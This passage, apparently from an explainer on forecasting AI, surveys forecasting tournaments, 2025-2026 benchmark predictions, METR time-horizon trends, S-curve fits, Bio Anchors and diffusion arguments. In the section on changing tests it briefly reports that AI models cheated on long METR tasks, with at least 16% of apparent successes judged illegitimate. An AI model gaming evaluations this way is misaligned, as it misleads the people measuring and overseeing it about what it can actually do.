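In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much risk other people saw. The difference between their short-term and long-term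 forecasts doesn't show that they were wrong, because someone can consistently have ordinary expectations for 2025 and believe that much more powerful systems will be dangerous in 2060.

The experts in the tournament may not represent experts in general. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement with a strong interest in such risks, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

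Small probabilities are hard to elicit. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk roughly a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this. A figure such as 3% could therefore partly reflect how the question was asked.

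The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Knowing who forecast the near future well is therefore little help in deciding whose view of long-term risk to follow.

The test could probably have detected only a strong link. It used 38 questions on several subjects, most participants were about equally accurate, and those most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about the near future. When two groups make the same short-term predictions, the results can't show which is right about 2100. The superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks are therefore little evidence about whether 0.38% is too low, though they are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI progress. Some questions that might separate the groups resolve in 2030. For example,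 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress did well at predicting AI benchmark results in 2025. The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of that year. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they weren't a cross-section of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

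| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
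| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, especially cybersecurity. It underestimated revenue by much more. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, $6.4 billion, the respondents' usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The respondents also expected public worry about technology to increase much more than it did.

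Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

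Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the earlier tournament, people who thought the risk was high were likewise about as accurate as those who thought it was low. So we can't yet use people's accuracy about next year's benchmarks to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

Some individual predictions for 2025 also overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with verdicts, includes a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 that a small company would have AGI by the end of the year. Neither happened. The AI critic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would pass more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by then. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google,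 forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy", but it came true.

Most of these people gave a single date or number. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as how well the best system would do in a contest. For each, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If they are well calibrated, about one range in ten will not contain the answer. In February 2025 Carlini thought it was too early to grade the forecasts, and most of the questions are still open. The evidence that forecasters' ranges are too narrow comes mainly from Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 researcher survey, where outcomes that forecasters had thought very unlikely repeatedly happened.

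### A panel that keeps updating

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. It repeats some questions, which lets researchers see how panelists change their minds as well as how accurate they were.

The experts' median date for AGI, published in June 2026, was 2050. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

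AI had nearly reached one of the panel's end-of-year forecasts before the survey closed. On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success on software tasks was about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The increase since 20 April was about 85% of what the experts had expected by the end of the year.

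This shows that the panel still underestimated progress four years after the tournament, even on a measure with a well-known trend. The dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late, because the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation as well as software.

The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct its description of one set of LEAP answers after critics pointed out a mistake. It had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress", out of three descriptions, as the best match for events, but it first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. These can be very different. Someone certain that progress would fall halfway between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect the panel to split evenly, and so answer 50%, without thinking that rapid progress had an even chance of happening.

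There is some evidence that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with a formula based only on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula on both sets of questions, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on the AI questions. Metaculus may simply have asked harder questions about AI.

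### Who was closest in 2025 and 2026?

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd thinks only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

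A forecast that is off by a year can still matter to anyone who acts on the date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In September it was writing far less than that across the software industry. A firm that had stopped hiring programmers because of his forecast would have been short of staff, even if he was right about the direction.

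The results also differ by type of question, with the largest misses in mathematics. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. He put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

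Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Revenue was well above most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the leading company's revenue too low. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the industry's leading companies may prove too high.

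Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Todd also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably go on much as normal for a while. These forecasts deserve less credit than a correct forecast about mathematics, because the economy rarely changes much in 18 months, whatever the technology. But anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026 was wrong, and people could badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its wider effects so far.

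Todd's choice of questions limits how widely his ranking applies. He drew mainly on his own earlier article and on LEAP, and most of the items he discusses are benchmarks or company revenues, which have been among the fastest-moving measures of AI. More questions about robots, hospitals or public opinion might have changed the result. He also judged the groups on different material. Panelists answered fixed questions with numbers, while company leaders made public remarks, usually without probabilities, and somebody has to decide which remarks to count.

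The timing of his check made underestimates easier to find. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so in October a forecast for the end of 2026 could already be proved too low, but not too high. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament had the same bias, because it could be scored in 2025 only if AI had won gold by then. The three benchmark questions in that tournament had fixed dates, so their results are better evidence that people underestimated progress.

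Nearly all of Todd's examples also come from one period, when AI was improving faster than its earlier trend. Part of the problem was that forecasters didn't know whether this would last. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same cautious forecasts might have looked sensible.

How much to correct a forecast of AI's abilities depends on whether the forecaster has already corrected it, so it would be a mistake to move every forecast earlier. The people whom Epoch AI scored already expected fast progress, and their median forecast for software engineering was too high. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he adjusted them at the end of 2025.

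## Why is a fast trend so hard to extend?

Many forecasts of AI's abilities extend a past trend. A forecaster chooses a measure, works out how fast it has been rising, and calculates when it will reach a level that matters. The calculation is simple, but a modest error in the growth rate, the shape of the curve or the choice of measure can move the date by years.

### Small differences in the growth rate

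Forecasters often extend the trend in AI's time horizon, because it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures or estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, then has an AI system attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for any task length, and reads the time horizon off the curve.

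If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the time *t* that it takes to reach a target is:

*t* = *d* × log₂(target ÷ current value)

In its latest figures, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR put the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the longer horizon divided by the current one. Counting a week as 40 hours, a work month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 5.6.

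In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had given three other doubling times, for different periods. The date depends heavily on which one a forecaster uses:

| Doubling time | Models covered | Months to a work month | Months to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 6 | 16 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 7 | 20 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 9 | 24 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 13 | 36 |

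Counting from November 2026, AI would reach the work-year target in spring 2028 at the fastest rate and near the end of 2029 at the slowest. Those two rates give dates seven months apart for the nearer target and 20 months apart for the further one, because an error in the rate accumulates with each doubling. Each rate is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year target 20 to 30 months away.

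A mistake about the starting value usually matters less than one about the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, an error of that size, or 1.2 doublings, would move the forecast date for any target by about four months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

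The choice of target can matter even more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) suggests that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI systems that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing the work of others. Eighty hours is one doubling from the latest figure, while a work year is more than five doublings away. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that they never write down.

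### Slow early gains on benchmarks

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system solves. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100. It usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain.

Odds make the steps easier to compare. A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02, and a score of 50% means odds of 1. On a standard S-curve the odds double at regular intervals, so their logarithm, the log-odds, rises in a straight line. The same doubling adds very different numbers of percentage points:

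| Starting score | Score after the odds double | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Suppose the best system scores 2% on a benchmark and its odds of a correct answer double every six months. After a year the score is 7.5%, a gain of about 5.5 points. A forecaster who expected the same gain every year would predict 24% after four years, but the score would be 84%.

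Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His rule that each doubling is an equal step works well for low scores but fails for higher ones, since it would take a score from 50% to 100% in a single step.

Even a forecaster who rightly used an S-curve would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 24% to 41% during 2025, slightly more than one doubling of the odds. At that rate it would have reached about 56% by September 2026. It reached 94% instead, which took about four and a half doublings in nine months. The S-curve explains part of the jump in percentage points, but the odds also started doubling much faster.

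The time horizon avoids the ceiling, because tasks can always be longer. But multiplying it by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

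The best systems crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore have come from the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to about 40 hours.

### Exponential or S-curve?

A capability that is growing exponentially may be on the lower part of an S-curve, because an exponential and an S-curve are almost impossible to tell apart until growth slows. If an S-curve has a ceiling *L*, then when it reaches a height *y*, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction *y* ÷ (*L* − *y*). The exponential is 1% higher when the S-curve is at a hundredth of its ceiling, and 11% higher at a tenth. It is twice as high as the S-curve at half the ceiling, and ten times as high at nine-tenths.

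Time horizon estimates are far too uncertain to show an 11% gap. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. There would also be little warning of a slowdown, because an S-curve that initially doubles every 3.6 months takes less than a year to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. It adds that when researchers fit an S-curve to only the early data, small differences in that data can produce "wildly different" ceilings.

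METR had calculated that if growth followed an S-curve, the midpoint was far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's own figures to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. They argued that growth might already be slowing.

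Their S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The comparison was unfair, as they partly acknowledged. They measured the errors in minutes, so the few newest models, with the longest time horizons, dominated the total. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a doubling the same weight at any length. The S-curve also had three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

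An S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. The leading models had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Later models far exceeded that. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of about 40 hours is more than ten times the implied ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the January change had raised recent models' estimates by at most 55%.

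Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the training in step-by-step reasoning that companies introduced in 2024. The curves' midpoints were in November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of several S-curves can keep growing rapidly for a long time, because each new technique takes off as the last one levels off, but that it flattens once new techniques stop arriving.

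Growth had not visibly slowed five months after the second midpoint, which is evidence against the dates in this model but not against the idea that progress depends on a supply of new techniques, which nobody can guarantee. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they were right on that narrower point. If the true ceiling were 400 hours, the latest figure would be a tenth of it, and the curve so far would be within about 11% of an exponential. AI would pass the work-month mark but never reach the work-year mark. The data are consistent with this ceiling, but they give no reason to prefer it to one of 4,000 hours.

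### The change of pace in 2024

A trend can also change speed without being near any limit. When METR first reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, growth seemed to have been faster since 2024, but the faster rate was based on only a handful of models, so a few good releases in a row could have produced it by chance.

The evidence was still unclear in August 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He had seen reasonable arguments that it would reach eight hours by August, but it had reached only a little over two. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much.

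There was a plausible reason to expect the slower pace to return. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. At first it used a small share of their computing power, so they could multiply that amount many times over. Once it used a large share, the amount could grow only as fast as their total computing power.

Todd says he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and that progress then followed the faster one. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 11 and a four-month one multiplies it by 64. Someone who thinks the two equally likely might forecast a factor of 26, halfway between them on a log scale, which neither trend predicts. A better forecast would give a range wide enough to include both, even though it would seem less precise.

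Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster pace was real. She gave a 60% chance that the year-end figure would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

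METR's latest figure of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. METR has changed its tasks since then, and new models could still raise the figure before the year ends. But she may have underestimated the change in pace in January and overcorrected in March.

The pace may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Across that interval, progress that took two years at the old pace would take between eight and 18 months. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted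 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The time horizon shows no clear sign of this second change. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. But the two estimates used different tasks, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown either.

### When the test changes

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 changed the trend without any new AI systems. The revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which would bring the work-year target more than six months closer.

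Test developers also run out of hard tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score too high to be distinguished. The new METR tasks lasted a much shorter time, and by February METR (2026) described them as nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

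METR (2026) warned in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of growth at the latest rate.

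Other models' results have similar problems on a smaller scale. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

Linking AI's abilities to computing power, which is easier to define, could help forecasters avoid these problems, but they would need to know how much computing power was used to train each system and how well it performs. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026, and found both a public estimate of training compute and a public METR time horizon for only seven.

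All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute, but none had a METR time horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Outsiders therefore know least about what went into the most advanced systems.

A fall in investment would slow the rise in time horizons sharply if growing computing power caused most of it, but less if better training methods did. We can't separate the two causes with data from only seven systems, which their developers didn't choose as an experiment.

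Costa also compared the old and new METR tasks, using seven systems that METR had tested on both. A doubling on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, approximately, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Joining the two sets of results into one line therefore shows a change of pace that didn't happen. He calculates that researchers would need about 31 systems tested on both versions to reliably detect a difference of 10%.

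METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. A bias in its tasks or scoring could affect all 52, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements would be. Costa's sample doesn't include every AI system, and the proportions might differ in a complete list. He concludes only that a forecast with a date should specify which version of which test it refers to, not that forecasting AI is impossible.

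Even a well-measured trend may not hold for other kinds of work. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in the November update, the leading models still did worse than people on open-ended work that required judgement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap using figures that OpenAI published about its own research. He estimates that benchmark trends implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. For real research tasks at OpenAI, his central estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. If both horizons grew at METR's latest rate, real work would be about two years behind the benchmarks. Naam finds that the horizon on real tasks grew more slowly than that between June and October, which would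 make the delay longer.

Naam's exact ratio isn't reliable, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, and critics say some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the ratio is ten times too large, the remaining gap would be almost four doublings, or more than a year.

### One wrong number in a large model

More elaborate models have more inputs that can be wrong. The best-known example is Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs by adulthood. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was around 2050.

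Three trends determined the date in Cotra's forecast: the falling price of computation, the growth of spending, and algorithmic progress, or better methods that need less computation for the same result. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She chose a slower rate than the only systematic estimate she had, from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who had found a halving every 16 months in image recognition. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models.

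Over ten years, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every eight months.

In a simplified version of the model, an error in the rate of algorithmic progress alone can move the forecast date by 14 years. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times more computation than developers can afford today, which is about 40 doublings. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years and spending doubles every two, together they contribute 0.9 doublings a year. Algorithmic progress adds 0.4 doublings a year at the slower rate, which makes the wait 31 years, or 1.5 at the faster rate, which makes it 17.

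In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 after revising several of her assumptions. Some critics suspect that social pressure influenced her original date, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input until the date seemed respectable again. The number of assumptions she later revised shows that she could have done this. But she published her reasoning, and the one study available to her also gave a rate that was far too slow.

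Readers of a forecasting model can check which input changes the predicted date most and how much evidence supports that input. Bio Anchors based its estimate of algorithmic progress on one study of a different kind of AI.

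## Why might AI's effects be harder to predict than its abilities?

Forecasters can use a trend line to estimate when AI will be able to do a week of a lawyer's work, but not whether law firms will use it, what they will charge, or whether courts will allow it. Those outcomes depend on decisions by many people, who react to one another and to forecasts.

### From a capable system to a changed society

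Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, uses law to illustrate the first few steps. An AI company trains a better language model, a software firm builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms start using the tool. After that, the law firms have to reorganise their work, and judges, lawmakers and voters may respond.

Each step between an AI system's abilities and their effects can delay or change the result. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that shows little about how well it can prepare a filing, so a legal product built on it may disappoint. A law firm may buy the tool, but its staff may rarely use it. A firm that bills by the hour loses income by finishing faster unless it changes its prices. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents cheaply, they may file more of them, leaving their clients' costs as high as before. Lawmakers may also ban AI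 from giving legal advice.

The same model could therefore bring cheap legal help to millions of people, longer lawsuits at the old price, or very little change. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the model would be couldn't tell which would happen.

Timing also becomes less certain at each step. Suppose a capability will arrive between 2027 and 2029. Building a reliable product then takes one to three years, adoption by most firms takes two to ten, and reorganising the work takes three to 15. The full effect could arrive any time from 2033 to 2057. Knowing the exact date of the capability would shorten that 24-year range by only two years. In practice the steps overlap, and they are unlikely to all be fast or all be slow, so a sensible forecast would be somewhat narrower.

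### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute around these steps. They distinguish four processes:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, which can require changes to firms, laws and social norms.

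Invention can be very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They think this would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of statistics to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways hard to notice during testing. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting that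 the doctor already suspected sepsis.

The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence than the sepsis case, because organisations may keep a simple method if the complicated one doesn't predict people's behaviour any better, even if the complicated one is safe.

Products also take longer to develop when their mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it was better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make the cars safe enough for one set of roads before they could gather data on harder ones.

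For less dangerous work, Narayanan and Kapoor point to how little time people spent using AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so AI can't learn it from documents. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to find out by trial and error what works.

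The essay makes recommendations as well as forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access, and they expect more and more human work to be specifying and supervising what AI does. They want governments to prepare society to absorb many kinds of shock. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence because they think people working with AI will generally keep up with AI working alone. To make this testable, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

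### Old factories and old machines

The economic historian Paul David analysed the main precedent, the decades it took for electricity to make American factories more productive. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to be placed where the shafts could reach. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little.

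The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the flow of production. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, because workers had more autonomy in the new factories. No one could have calculated the best layout from the properties of the motor, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers wrongly imagine that the world is already digital and that a new AI system will quickly change what happens on the factory floor. A website can release new features every hour because releasing software costs almost nothing and mistakes are easy to undo. Physical equipment is expensive, so its owners keep it for decades. At the time, most factories, including new ones, still used a type of electronic controller introduced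 in 1968, and one large manufacturer of this equipment aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. Brooks had seen factory computers still running a version of Windows from 1990.

Brooks's example of GPS, the satellite navigation system, shows why it is hard to predict both what effects a technology will have and when. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to guide weapons, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it in combat in 1991. Farmers now use GPS to decide which seeds to plant in each part of a field, and it also helps to synchronise the electricity grid. Engineers in 1978 could work out how precisely the satellites would locate a receiver, but they didn't imagine most of these uses.

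Brooks also wrote in 2017 that AGI research was mostly stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least 50 years old. That judgement has proved much less accurate than his argument about deployment.

### Reasons to expect faster change

Brooks's argument is strongest for factories, vehicles and buildings. Much office work already happens on connected computers, so a software company can give millions of people AI by updating their word processor, without waiting for old machines to wear out.

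AI may also help with its own adoption, which an electric motor could not do. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a firm's old database, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. This would shorten some of the steps, but it wouldn't supply knowledge that nobody at the firm has written down or settle an argument between two departments over who loses staff.

Use of AI and spending on it have grown faster than many people expected, and AI companies' revenue has beaten most forecasts. But revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, and a firm can spend heavily on a tool before it knows whether the tool saves money.

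Some people think sufficiently advanced AI would break the historical pattern. Williams describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. On this view, delays in adopting today's AI are weak evidence about the effects of much more capable systems, which could design better factories, run their own companies and outcompete firms that were slow to change. Evidence from current products can't refute this view, but the view leaves open how such systems would get permission to build, or run medical trials on people, faster than the law allows.

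### How the argument has changed

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) disputes the claim that AI is being adopted rapidly. It argues that giving people access to a product is only deployment, and that diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

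However, that example also shows how quickly a barrier to use can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose between ordinary and thinking models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Most of the delay had come from having to select the model in a menu, rather than from users needing years to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. That forecast will be easy to check, at least roughly. But they also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their framework, because it concerns what happens after a technology is invented. Testing the framework requires evidence about how people use AI and what the consequences are.

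Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, has changed more. In 2025 they gave it little attention because they thought the field was nowhere near achieving it and that obstacles outside the technology would still limit its effects. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

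In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow change. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. In their view, many people end the analysis there without asking whether regulators could make testing faster, for example by accepting more evidence from computer simulations. The speed at which AI spreads therefore depends partly on political choices, which makes past technologies a less reliable guide to it. With faster testing, AI could change medicine sooner than the history of earlier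 drugs suggests.

### What happened in 2026

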